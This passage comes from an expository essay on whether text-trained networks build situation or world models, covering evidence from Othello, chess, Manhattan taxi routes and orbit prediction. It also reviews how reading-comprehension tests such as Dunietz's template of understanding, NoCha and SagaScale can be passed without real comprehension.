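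Othello-GPT therefore shows that a network trained only to continue sequences of symbols can learn to represent the situation that the symbols describe. Researchers usually call its representation of the board a "world model", but like Marcus's record of a chess position, it is closer to a situation model. The network did have unusually favourable conditions, which stories do not provide. Its lists of moves left out nothing that had happened, every move was relevant, and nearly every prediction depended on the state of the board.

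### One board or many rules

Even if Othello-GPT represents the board, its method may be messy. Mitchell describes a 2024 blog post by a group of student researchers, who concluded that the network relies on many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One unit in the network follows roughly this rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". Any one rule can be wrong, but together they nearly always give the right board. Mitchell compares them to the epicycles in Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of planets well but were hard to adapt. Rules about particular squares would be harder to transfer to a 100-square board than a player's understanding of Othello.

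Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for such rules systematically in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. Short decision trees accounted well for 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer. Switching off the units that respond to a particular line of discs did much more damage where that line made a move legal than where another line did. But the effects were incomplete, so the rules explain only part of what the network does.

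These findings are better evidence about how the network computes the board than about whether it has one, since the rule about A4 is itself a rule for updating a board. A person would replay the game one move at a time, but Nanda and colleagues point out that a network like Othello-GPT would need one layer per move to do this, and it has only eight. It has to compute the position from all the moves at once, and using many overlapping rules may be a sensible way to do that.

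Other evidence counts more directly against a single board model. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the correct moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a simpler method may be enough to find them. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its moves in these late positions, which suggests that it uses both the board and a simpler method.

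Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what networks carry over to a new task. They gave each Othello position an arbitrary label, trained networks further on a few labelled examples, and looked at how the networks labelled the rest. A network that relied on the board should label different positions independently, but the networks they tested tended to give similar labels to positions with the same legal next moves. A network that the team trained on simulated orbits predicted the paths of planets accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its outputs implied laws of gravity that made no sense and varied with the sample of data.

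The training task helps explain the Othello result. The network's score at each step depends only on the set of legal moves, and the network has access to the whole list of earlier moves each time it predicts. Unlike a person who has put down a book, it never has to keep a complete situation in memory.

The network's training data also matters. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) recounts Vafa's earlier finding that a network trained on championship games can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another, even when both lead to the same board. A network trained on random games does much better, though Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it assigns to illegal moves rises to about 7% near the end of a game.

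Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested chess networks more severely. Their best networks made legal moves up to 99.98% of the time in ordinary tests. In a harder test, an opponent chose whichever of its own legal moves was most likely to draw an illegal reply. Against a network trained on 10 million random games, this opponent forced an illegal move in 97% of games. It succeeded in less than 40% of games against a network trained on 16 million human games, but in 86% when each game began with 60 random moves. The second network had looked reliable mainly because its games stayed similar to those in its training data.

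When these networks made an illegal move, the move was often also illegal on the board that a probe read from them. So the networks carried information about the position that they did not fully use in their predictions. This doesn't overturn the results of the Othello interventions, because Balogh and Jelasity probed only the final layer, where a network may already have finished using the board. The Othello researchers altered activity in earlier layers.

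### What capable agents must have learned

A mathematical result from Google DeepMind seems to offer the model-building view something stronger than experiments with games. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned how its environment works. They assume the following:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always has at least two actions to choose from. An action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always observes the full state.
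- A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as finding an engineer and then reporting a fault, or a choice between such sequences.
- For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

The theorem then states that someone who knew only what the agent would do when given each goal could calculate an estimate P̂ of every probability P, with an error of at most

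|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose an action works half the time and an agent has a failure rate of 10%. If the agent can handle goals with two steps, the bound is about 0.75, which is too loose to be useful. At 100 steps it is about 0.07, and at 1,000 steps about 0.02. The longer the plans an agent can carry out, the more accurately it must have learned what its actions do.

The proof works by giving the agent choices between goals. Suppose a robot has a lever that sometimes opens a door. It can aim for the door to open at most 30 times in 100 pulls, or more than 30 times, and its first action commits it to one aim. A capable robot picks the more likely aim. An observer can estimate how often the lever works by changing the number 30 and seeing where the robot switches. Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on agents in a simulated world with 20 states.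 The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the estimates were still accurate on average.

None of this carries over directly to a system that reads stories. The theorem is about agents that choose actions to reach goals, and a network that predicts text doesn't act to reach goals in the story. The agent in the theorem also sees the whole state of its environment, but the key story is difficult because no sentence mentions the empty chest. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses environments that the agent sees only in part, but it is still about agents. Stories also contain changes that nobody can undo, such as eating an apple, so a character can't always get from one state to another.

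The theorem also recovers a world model rather than a situation model. The probabilities describe how chests and keys behave, but not whether a particular chest is empty. They also may not determine which of two simultaneous events caused the other. Richens and colleagues specify that they prove a model is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan.

A second theorem in the same paper shows that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any of these probabilities. This doesn't help the sceptics, even though a language model's training also scores one token at a time, because predicting the next token already means modelling how text continues. Neither theorem settles whether a language model also models the events behind the text. Both apply more naturally to a language model acting as an agent, such as one playing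 a text adventure in which it has to find the key and open the door.

### From useful to learned

Even if a situation model would help a network predict text, training may not produce one. Training scores only the network's predictions, so a simpler method that predicts the same words gets the same score.

Networks often find simpler methods than modeling the situation. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell recalls a network that learned to classify skin lesions as malignant when the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions. A language model from 2019 seemed able to judge whether one sentence implied another, but it was relying on superficial features such as how many words the two shared. It did much worse on sentences where those features didn't predict the answer.

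A language model could also get the key story right without representing the chest as empty. It might avoid the apple because the story hasn't mentioned one, and favour the door because characters in adventure games usually use a key soon after they find it. To distinguish these shortcuts from a situation model, one could change the story so that the chest also held an apple, which you took out and ate a page earlier. The words "apple" and "chest" would then occur together, and a system that relied on association might continue as if the apple were still in the chest.

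A network might gain little from a full model of the situation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one word in a thousand depends on an unstated fact about the situation, and that shortcuts work for nine out of ten of these words. For the tenth, suppose they give the correct word a sixteenth of the probability that a situation model would. The shortcuts would then add four bits of surprisal every 10,000 words, or 0.0004 bits per word. That is tiny compared with the uncertainty about style, topic and choice of phrase that no situation model can remove.

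But it is not zero, and over a trillion words of training it comes to 400 million bits. Once a network has learned the easy regularities, rare failures like these make up a larger share of the error it can still reduce. A network that relies on shortcuts also needs more of them as situations become more varied, while a general way of updating a model of the situation works for new stories too. This is the best reason to expect larger networks with more training to come closer to situation models. Mitchell gives a reason for doubt: people may form compact models because their memory is limited, and a network with room for an enormous number of specific rules has less need to.

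Random games contain no habits of play to copy, so a network has to work out which moves are legal. In championship games, players repeat openings and prefer good moves, so a network can predict many moves by imitation, which may reduce the pressure to track the state of the game. Most writing is probably more like the championship games, since people tend to tell stories about familiar kinds of events in familiar ways. If so, a language model should be best at tracking facts that later sentences often depend on, such as who has the key, and worst at those that rarely affect the wording, such as which way someone is facing.

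## The case that text-trained systems build partial and inconsistent models

On the partial view, training on text leads systems to build models of situations, but these models are normally incomplete. A language model might keep track of who has a key, for example, but not of which way someone is facing. The models also work better for some kinds of text than others, and can contradict themselves.

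### Versions of the partial view

One version of the case draws on evidence about the human brain. In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) distinguish formal competence, knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, using the language in the world. People rely on different brain areas for the two. People with global aphasia have lost nearly all their language but can still play chess and reason about cause and effect. The brain's language areas also don't appear to track structure above the clause. Other areas follow the plot of a story, whether or not it is told in words.

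Mahowald and colleagues argue that predicting words teaches a network formal competence but not necessarily functional competence, which includes keeping a situation model up to date. One of their examples is a model that follows "Arthur doesn't own a dog" with "The dog is brown." They don't think functional competence is out of reach, since text contains so much information about the world. But they suspect that a network would need, or at least benefit from, separate mechanisms for it, like those people have. The evidence from human brains supports this only weakly, because our ancestors could presumably follow events long before they could talk, while a network learns both skills at once from the same text.

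Chang and Bergen (2023) surveyed more than 250 studies in *Language Model Behavior* and concluded that language models build "coherent but brittle situation models". The evidence they cite supports "brittle" better than "coherent". GPT-3, a model from 2020, answered questions about the states of things in a passage only slightly better than chance. It did better when the passage stated the answer, and rewording a question could change its reply. Most of the models in the survey were trained only to predict text, and all of them are now old, so the survey doesn't show how often current systems fail.

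A model can also be sound but narrow. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) defines a local world model as one that works for only some states of the world. Its example is the study that the story of the key and the chest comes from. The researchers tuned their language model on descriptions from a small, specific domain, and there is no evidence that the model's representation of that domain would explain how it handles other text.

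These versions differ in strength, and a distinction from the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate them. In the weak sense, a system has a world model if someone can decode the state of the world from its internal activity. In the strong sense, the model must also be coherent and support generalisation to new situations, and the system must use it. The same distinction applies to situation models. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the evidence mostly shows that language models have world models in the weak sense. People write only about what they find worth describing, so a system that learns from their writing ends up with something like "a collection of partly inconsistent sketches". Human readers don't always meet the strong standard either, since they often fail to keep track of space.

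### How to measure coherence

Almost any mixture of right and wrong answers fits the view that text-trained systems build partial and inconsistent models, so the view is hard to test without measuring how coherent a system's model is. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to measure coherence using only a system's outputs. Their test applies to any world with a finite number of states where each step is either invalid or leads to exactly one next state, such as a board game or a street map.

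Let V(q) be the set of all continuations, of any length, that are valid from state q. What can validly come next depends only on the current state, so two sequences that lead to the same state have the same valid continuations. Conversely, if V(q) and V(r) were identical for two states q and r, no continuation could distinguish them, and we could count them as one state. So two sequences lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are valid after both. This is the idea behind the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result in formal language theory.

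Let M(s) be the set of continuations a system accepts after a sequence s, meaning those in which the system assigns every step a probability above some minimum, such as 1%. A system can mistakenly treat one state as two or two states as one, and each mistake has its own measure.

If two sequences, s₁ and s₂, lead to the same state, a coherent system accepts the same continuations after both, so M(s₁) = M(s₂). Each such pair scores 1 if the system treats the sequences as equivalent and 0 if it does not. The **compression score** is the average over many pairs.

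**Distinction.** Take two sequences that lead to different states, q₁ and q₂. Let B be the set of continuations that are valid from q₁ but not from q₂, each cut off at the first step that makes the difference. Recall is the share of B that the system accepts after s₁ but not after s₂:

recall = |B ∩ (M(s₁) \ M(s₂))| / |B|

The backslash means "but not in". Let B′ be the corresponding set for the system, containing the continuations that it accepts after s₁ but not after s₂, cut off in the same way. Precision is the share of these that really do separate the two states:

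precision = |B′ ∩ (V(q₁) \ V(q₂))| / |B′|

Earlier tests mostly checked whether a system's next step was valid. Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to show why that is not enough. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A system that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 keeps no record of the board. Its next move is still valid on more than 99% of boards, because columns are rarely full. It also gets a perfect compression score, because it treats all boards alike. Only its recall, which is zero, shows that it does not track the board.

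### The test applied to a story

Here are three very short stories:

1. A lantern was shining in the kitchen. Nora switched it off and took it up to the attic.
2. Nora found a lantern in the cellar, switched off. She took it up to the attic.
3. Nora found a lantern in the cellar, switched on. She took it up to the attic.

| Continuation | After story 1 | After story 2 | After story 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
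| She put it on the floor. | valid | valid | valid |
| She switched it on. | valid | valid | invalid |
| She read a letter by its light. | invalid | invalid | valid |
| It lit up the kitchen. | invalid | invalid | invalid |

Stories 1 and 2 use different words but end in the same situation, with Nora in the attic and the lantern off. A coherent reader must accept and reject the same continuations after both. A system that relied on associations between words might be more likely to accept a continuation in which the kitchen lights up after story 1, because that story mentions a kitchen and a shining lantern. This would lower its compression score.

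Stories 2 and 3 differ by one word, and a coherent reader must tell them apart. The continuation "She put it on the floor" doesn't show whether a reader has done so, because it is valid after both. The difference may not show until much later, for instance if Nora puts the lantern down, goes to bed and can't sleep because of the light.

The test fits stories less well than street maps. A later sentence can refer to the past, so "She took it back to the kitchen" suits story 1 but not story 2. Strictly, two stories with different histories therefore never reach the same state, and a tester has to leave out continuations that refer to earlier events. Few continuations are strictly impossible either, since the lantern might have a timer. A version of the test for stories would have to measure whether a system gives each continuation about the same probability after both stories.

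### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tried the test on networks trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride was written as an origin and a destination, followed by compass directions such as "north" or "southeast". The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them. They trained one network on 2.9 million shortest routes, another on 31 million routes that were shortest after they randomly changed the length of each street to imitate traffic, and a third on 91 million random walks.

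All three seemed to know the city. Given a new origin and destination, they produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. A probe could usually read the taxi's current intersection from their internal activity, so they had a world model in the weak sense. The coherence scores were much less impressive:

| Training routes | Next turn valid | Location read by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
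|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The networks trained on sensible routes rarely treated two routes to the same place alike. Even the network trained on random walks did so only half the time, though it was very good at telling different places apart.

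This mattered in practice when the researchers introduced detours, sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random valid one. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%. With a 10% chance it fell to 8%, and with a 50% chance it fell to zero. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97% of the time with a 50% chance of a detour, and 74% of the time with a 75% chance.

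The team also drew the map that each network's routes implied, assuming real streets wherever possible. The random-walk network's map had flyovers above other streets and streets that ran in impossible directions. Scattered errors can't explain this, because when the researchers put errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

The compression test is strict. A network can fail it on a pair of routes because it gives one wrong turn a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other, putting the two on opposite sides of the test's threshold. Balogh and Jelasity criticise the test for depending on an arbitrary threshold of this kind. But the detour results don't depend on a threshold, and they also show that the networks trained on sensible routes are fragile.

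*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) later examined the random-walk network's internal activity and found a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan. If the map is that accurate, the network's routes are inconsistent because of how it tracks its position and uses the map, rather than because it lacks one. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the experiment with six passes through the data, because the networks were still improving after the single pass in the original study. Training a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn produced a more consistent map. Some of the incoherence may therefore come from the training method rather than from learning from sequences itself.

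The training routes mattered here much as the training games did in Othello. Van Duijn and colleagues explain both results by how much of the map or game the training data covers. Random walks and random play cover nearly all of it, while taxi drivers and good players keep to a small part.

### What networks carry over to new tasks

A system with a coherent model of a situation should be able to use it for more than predicting the next step. The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues tests this with an "inductive bias probe". An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others when the examples fit more than one. The researchers train a network further on arbitrarily labelled positions, repeat this with many sets of labels, and examine the labels the network then gives rather than its internal activity. If the network has learned the states, it should give the same label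 to two sequences that lead to the same state (respecting state), and its labels for sequences that lead to different states should be unrelated (distinguishing state).

One of the test worlds is a line of five positions, on which an agent can step left, step right or stay put. All the networks trained on it made only valid moves. But the transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An older design that carries a running summary from each step to the next scored 0.78 and 0.92. Unlike a transformer, it can't look back at earlier steps, so it needs a good summary.

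Researchers trained networks to report the whole board in games of Othello. The reported boards were often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the real ones. The networks had recovered enough of the board to work out which moves could come next. The equivalent in reading would be to remember only the parts of a situation that might affect the next sentence.

The network trained on orbits had seen 10 million simulated sequences and predicted the planets' paths almost perfectly, but the forces it predicted implied laws of gravity that made no sense. The researchers found these laws by searching for the formula that best described those forces. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend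 on distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses and positions, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this failure to how the original study encoded the planets' positions. The study had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It never learned this well, and without a good measure of distance it couldn't find a law that depends on distance. When Liu and colleagues gave a network plain coordinates, and added noise during training to make it more stable, it learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also restricted its input to the most recent positions, it came to represent Newton's forces.

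The problem with bins doesn't apply to stories, but the effect of limited memory might. A network given the whole orbit could simply continue the curve, and it had to work out what moves the planet only when it was limited to the latest positions. A language model reading a story usually has access to the whole text, so it may also be able to continue the story without working out what causes the events.

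### Sequences chosen to cause errors

The taxi detours were random, and an opponent that deliberately seeks errors can cause more of them. Balogh and Jelasity call a network sound if its preferred next move is valid after every valid sequence. They trained 24 chess networks, varying the games and the training method, and none was sound. The opponent that chose moves to provoke illegal replies was the most effective at causing them. An opponent that played the moves to which the network assigned the lowest probability, another method from the taxi study, was about as effective as one that moved at random. A network can therefore handle unusual input and still have serious gaps in its model of the game.

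Some of those gaps are hard to explain if the networks rely on a record of the board. The training games were at most 150 moves long, and many of the networks suddenly became very unreliable beyond that point. The rules of chess don't change with the move number, so a network that worked only from the current position should not fail there. Training the networks to report the board alongside their moves barely changed how often they broke the rules, while training them on more games reliably helped.

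### Small networks and large ones

Defenders of the model-building view can reply that these networks are poor stand-ins for a modern language model. The chess networks have 86 million parameters, the network trained on orbits has 109 million, and even the largest taxi network has only 1.5 billion. Each learned a single narrow world from scratch. A large language model is trained on text about thousands of kinds of situation, so a general way of keeping track of them would be more useful to it.

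*From Word to World* (2025) gives this reply some support. It studied large language models that predict what happens next in text-based environments. With enough suitable training, the models kept a coherent state over long stretches. But their reliability depended on how well the training covered the environment, as the coverage explanation would predict.

Vafa and colleagues also tested eight large language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. Suppose one set of statements puts Ann in seat 1 and Ben in seat 2, and another puts Ben in seat 2 and Cal in seat 3. Both sets fix the same arrangement, so the same further statements are consistent with both. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression score was 0.21. The other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53. Size alone had evidently not made the models coherent, at least by 2024.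 Those models are now well behind the best systems, which can also write out the possible arrangements before they answer.

The results from the small networks show that a system can predict almost perfectly without a coherent model of its world, but they don't show that today's large models lack one.

### Whether a coherent model would be enough

Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that a system could have and use a coherent world model and still lack understanding. They define a world model as internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change.

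Their main example is a computer made of dominoes, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter imagined. The dominoes spring back up after they fall, and their layout tests whether a number is prime. When someone enters 641, one particular domino never falls. In a world model that tracks every domino, the only explanation is that the neighbouring dominoes never fell either. A person would want the explanation that 641 is prime, which no list of fallen dominoes contains.

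They make similar points about proofs and physics. A reader can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. Someone can picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits, as in Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, without knowing that Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

Gupta and Pruthi object to counting facts such as "641 is prime" among the states of a world model, because if anything can count as a state, no failure of understanding could count against the idea of a world model. This objection is fair, but it is weaker for stories. Psychologists included goals and causes in situation models before anyone tested a language model for one, so nobody is adding them to rescue a theory. The objection does apply to what lies outside a story's events, such as why the writer chose to tell it, since a reader can follow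 every event and still miss that the story is a satire.

### Questions of fact on which the views disagree

Some sceptics would deny that a system understands, no matter what it answered, so no experiment can settle that disagreement. The table lists what those who think evidence is relevant expect.

| Question | Sceptical view | Model-building view | Partial view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a system respond alike to two descriptions of the same situation? | Only if the wording is similar | Yes, and more so with better training | Often in familiar situations, less in unusual ones |
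| Does it keep track of people, objects and beliefs when a story is long or departs from routine? | No, it falls back on what usually happens | Yes | Yes for facts that later text tends to depend on |
| Does its internal activity represent the situation, and do its answers depend on this? | No, or the representation has no effect | Yes, and it updates the representation as it reads | In fragments, some of which its answers don't use |
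| Does it supply the commonsense knowledge that writers leave out? | Not where text gives few clues | Yes, because indirect clues are enough | Yes, with gaps where clues are scarce |
| Does it work out what caused an event in this particular story? | No, it gives the typical cause | Yes, even if the cause is unusual | Less reliably when the typical cause is a tempting alternative |
| Does it find the same things surprising as human readers do? | Only where patterns of wording explain it | Yes, including where only the situation explains it | For some aspects of a situation but not others |

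## What a comprehension test must ask

The most direct way to find out whether a system has built a model of a situation is to ask it about the situation. But a right answer is evidence of such a model only if the system would have struggled to find it without one. Many reading tests don't meet this condition, so a high score on them may have little to do with comprehension.

### Right answers without comprehension

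Some questions repeat the words of the sentence that answers them. To answer "What did Peter take to the fifth floor?", a system only has to find the sentence containing "to the fifth floor" and copy "the elevator". Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues observe in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (2020) that people tend to write such simple questions unless they have firm guidance.

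A popular test for systems that process very long texts has a similar weakness. The tester hides one sentence in a long document about something else, and the system has to retrieve it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) compares scores on this test with scores on judging claims about recent novels. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, found the hidden sentence every time in documents of 128,000 tokens. But it judged both claims correctly in only 40% of the pairs about novels, where guessing would give 25%.

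A system can sometimes answer questions about a passage without being given it. *∞Bench* (2024) includes four-option multiple-choice questions about whole novels. In *PRELUDE*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o about 100 of these questions without the novels, and the model answered 77% correctly.

One likely reason is that the model had been trained on the novels. ∞Bench changed the names of the main characters to try to stop this from helping. When Karpinska and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from the altered novels, however, it recognised the originals and identified the changes. But exposure doesn't always raise scores. *CLIPPER* (2025), a study of claims about 479 out-of-copyright books, reports that the models' likely exposure to the books made no difference to their initial results. Memory of a famous plot probably helps most with the events that people often write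 about.

Answer options can also give the answer away. If a test asks why a dog ran indoors and offers "to get out of the rain", "to post a letter" and "to cool the soup", a reader can choose correctly without the story. Dunietz and colleagues found signs of this with XLNet, a language model from 2019. XLNet scored 82% on RACE, a large set of multiple-choice questions from English lessons for Chinese school students. Its score fell by more than half when the researchers wrote new questions, with tempting wrong answers, for two RACE stories. The new questions also covered different content, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the options.

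### Deciding what a reader should know

Test designers have usually responded to shortcuts by making the questions harder. Some questions require several steps of reasoning, some require arithmetic, and others, called Winograd schemas, require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Dunietz and colleagues compare this to training as a sprinter by picking whichever gym exercises look hard. A few of the exercises will probably help, but they were chosen without first working out what a sprinter needs.

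One proposal is to decide what a reader should understand before anyone writes a question. The test then covers facts so obvious that a question writer wouldn't think of them. A teacher has no reason to ask whether a dog that has just run indoors is indoors. But a machine might miss this, and a program that reads legal complaints or patients' histories has to get such facts right.

For stories, Dunietz and colleagues set out the questions in a "template of understanding", which a tester fills in with the characters and events of a particular story. The questions fall into four groups, based on psychological research into what human readers track:

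- Spatial: where people and things are at each point, how they are positioned relative to each other, and where events happen.
- Temporal: what happens and in what order, and when each state of affairs begins and ends.
- Causal: how events and states physically bring about other events and states.
- Motivational: how characters' beliefs, desires and emotions lead them to act.

The template has no separate group for the people and objects involved, because Dunietz and colleagues expect that a system that can't tell who did what to whom will do badly on the other questions. They intend the template as a minimum, and it leaves out, for example, the story's message.

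### Rover and the rain

The answers to the template's questions about a story form a "record of understanding", written in plain English. Dunietz and colleagues give part of the record for a very short story. In the story, it is raining when Allie arrives and Rover runs out of the door. He barks when he feels the rain, then runs straight back inside.

In the spatial part of the record, Rover is in the yard from when he runs out until he runs back in, then in the house until the end. In the temporal part, Allie arrives just before Rover runs out, Rover barks just before he runs back in, and it is still raining at the end. The story doesn't mention a yard, a house, or the weather after Rover goes in.

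The motivational part explains why Rover ran back inside. Dunietz and colleagues treat every "why" question as a contrast between what happened and something that could have happened instead. Here the alternative is that Rover stays where he is. The answer is a causal chain that follows the actual world and the alternative world side by side:

| If Rover runs inside (actual world) | If Rover stays put (alternative world) | Facts about this story | General knowledge |
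|---|---|---|---|
| He will be inside. | He will be outside. | Rover is outside. | Running to a place gets you there. |
| He will not get rained on. | He will get rained on. | It is raining. | Rain falls on things outside but not on things inside. |
| He will have what he prefers. | He will not. | Rover would rather not get rained on. | Most dogs would rather not get rained on. |

The chain for an action runs through the consequences the character expects and ends with what the character wants. A chain for a physical event doesn't include wants. In another example, a plant is brown rather than green because it is unhealthy rather than healthy, and unhealthy because it gets little light rather than a lot.

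The right answer depends on the alternative. If the question were why Rover ran inside rather than walked, the chain in the table would not answer it, because walking would also have got him out of the rain. People rarely state the alternative when they ask why something happened, but listeners usually infer a sensible one.

In the table, the facts about this story belong to a situation model, while the general facts are commonsense knowledge. A system could recite every general fact and still lose track of where Rover is, or know where he is without knowing that dogs dislike rain. A tester who has written out the record can ask about each kind of fact separately.

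Annotators may write different records of the same story. One might record only that dogs dislike rain, while another might add that dogs dislike getting wet. Dunietz and colleagues suggest merging several people's records and weighting each fact by how many people include it. In a trial with five annotators and 12 stories, they mostly agreed about what caused what but divided the causal chains into steps differently. They agreed more about spatial details when they sketched each scene before writing, apparently because drawing made them notice positions that the story left implicit.

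### The 2020 pilot

Dunietz and colleagues wrote records for the two RACE stories and turned them into a test of 201 multiple-choice questions. Some wrong answers reused words from the story, and others were the right answer with a small change that altered its meaning. In one story, a man offers to guide Mr Green to a hotel but really wants a ride home. One question asks what happened when the two drove together (they came to a small house), and another asks how the man's directions turned out (they led to where he wanted to go).

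Both questions test whether the reader has understood the trick. Dunietz and colleagues call such a set of questions a variant group, and they sorted the 201 questions into 98 groups, nearly all of them pairs. They scored the test both by question and by group, giving credit for a group only if every answer in it was right.

| | XLNet | People | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each question separately | 37% | 96% | 15% |
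| Each variant group | 20% | 93% | 4% |

The people were two colleagues without technical degrees. XLNet did slightly worse on questions about space and time (33%) than on those about causes and motives (38%). The pilot used only two stories and one model that is now very old, so it provides little evidence about current systems, but its scoring method is still useful.

### What scoring by group adds

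If a system answered 37% of questions correctly and its two answers in each pair were independent, it would get both right in about 14% of pairs (0.37 × 0.37). If it instead answered correctly whenever it knew the underlying fact and wrongly otherwise, its answers in each pair would be both right or both wrong, so it would get both right in 37% of pairs. XLNet's 20% is much closer to 14% than to 37%, which suggests that most of its right answers did not come from a stable grasp of the fact.

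Even 20% may be too high, because some pairs are easier than others, and this alone makes right answers cluster. The same calculation doesn't work for people. Their group score of 93% would fit either pattern, since 0.96 × 0.96 is about 92%.

Scoring by group also prevents a system from earning credit by answering "true" every time. When each true claim is paired with a false one, that system gets half the claims right but none of the pairs. Group scoring doesn't help against a system that remembers the plot, because it can answer every version of the question from memory.

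### Questions about whole novels

The stories in the pilot were short. In *A Survey of Machine Narrative Reading Comprehension Assessments*, Sang, Mou and colleagues (2022) found that few tests at the time required a reader to connect events across a whole story. Several newer tests require this.

Karpinska and colleagues asked readers of recent novels to write 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, nearly all published in 2023 or 2024. One claim in each pair is true, and the other is the same except for a false detail. A system gets credit only if it judges both claims correctly. In an example on NoCha, the test's website, the system must judge whether a character called Nusis can work out what kind of portal a certain key opens. She can't, because the "key" is really a cure for poisoning.

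GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, labelled both claims correctly in 56% of pairs. Models averaged 60% on pairs that could be settled from one or two sentences of the book, and 42% on pairs that required the whole book. Other readers of the same novels agreed with 97% of the individual labels they checked. Assuming that their mistakes were unrelated, they would get both claims right in about 95% of pairs, which is the fair comparison with GPT-4o's 56%.

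*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 103 novels in English and Chinese. The researchers had a language model draft 11,584 questions with the help of online plot summaries, then discarded any that at least one of four leading models could answer without the book. This step removed most of the drafts. On the 1,124 questions that passed all the checks, no model scored above 12% without the book. With the full text, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 80% and did about as well on the longest novels as on the shortest.

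Some systems can now read a novel and answer most questions about it that they couldn't have answered from memory. Du and colleagues give no human score, but a perfect score is probably out of reach, because only 95 of the 100 questions they checked by hand were fully correct. They also dropped questions whose key terms rarely appear online, which may favour the memorable parts of a plot over the obvious facts that Dunietz and colleagues wanted to test.

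The test by Yu and colleagues makes memory less useful in another way. They had language models invent 795 episodes from characters' lives before the novels begin. People who knew the books well then labelled each episode as consistent with the novel or not. In one episode, Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, becomes an expert on poisons by secretly studying an ancient Indian medical text. This contradicts the novel, because Faria never shows such expertise in it. For 88% of the episodes, the answer depends on several parts of the book.

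On a sample of 100 episodes, people were right 82% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 69%, where guessing would give 50%. The gap grew when the researchers also required a valid reason for each answer. People then succeeded 79% of the time, but the systems tested this way succeeded only 43% to 51% of the time.

These results show that systems can give right answers for bad reasons, but they don't reliably show how well a system understands a book it has in full, because none of the systems was given a whole novel. They worked from memory, from web searches or from up to 40 short excerpts, while the people were judging books they already knew. The excerpts even made Gemini 2.5 Pro less accurate.

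People don't always do better than models on comprehension tests. In *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025), a model receives a whole novel and a piece of literary criticism with a quotation removed, and must supply the missing quotation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 62.5% of the time, while a human expert who took part of the test was right 55% of the time. The task requires some understanding of the novel, but it also rewards memory for wording, where a system with the full text in its input has an advantage.

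*NovelHopQA* (2025) reports that systems still answer questions about novel excerpts less accurately as the excerpts grow from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens and as the questions require more steps, from one to four. A system that kept an accurate model of the story as it read should lose less accuracy as the text gets longer, though people also forget details of long books.

### Plot holes

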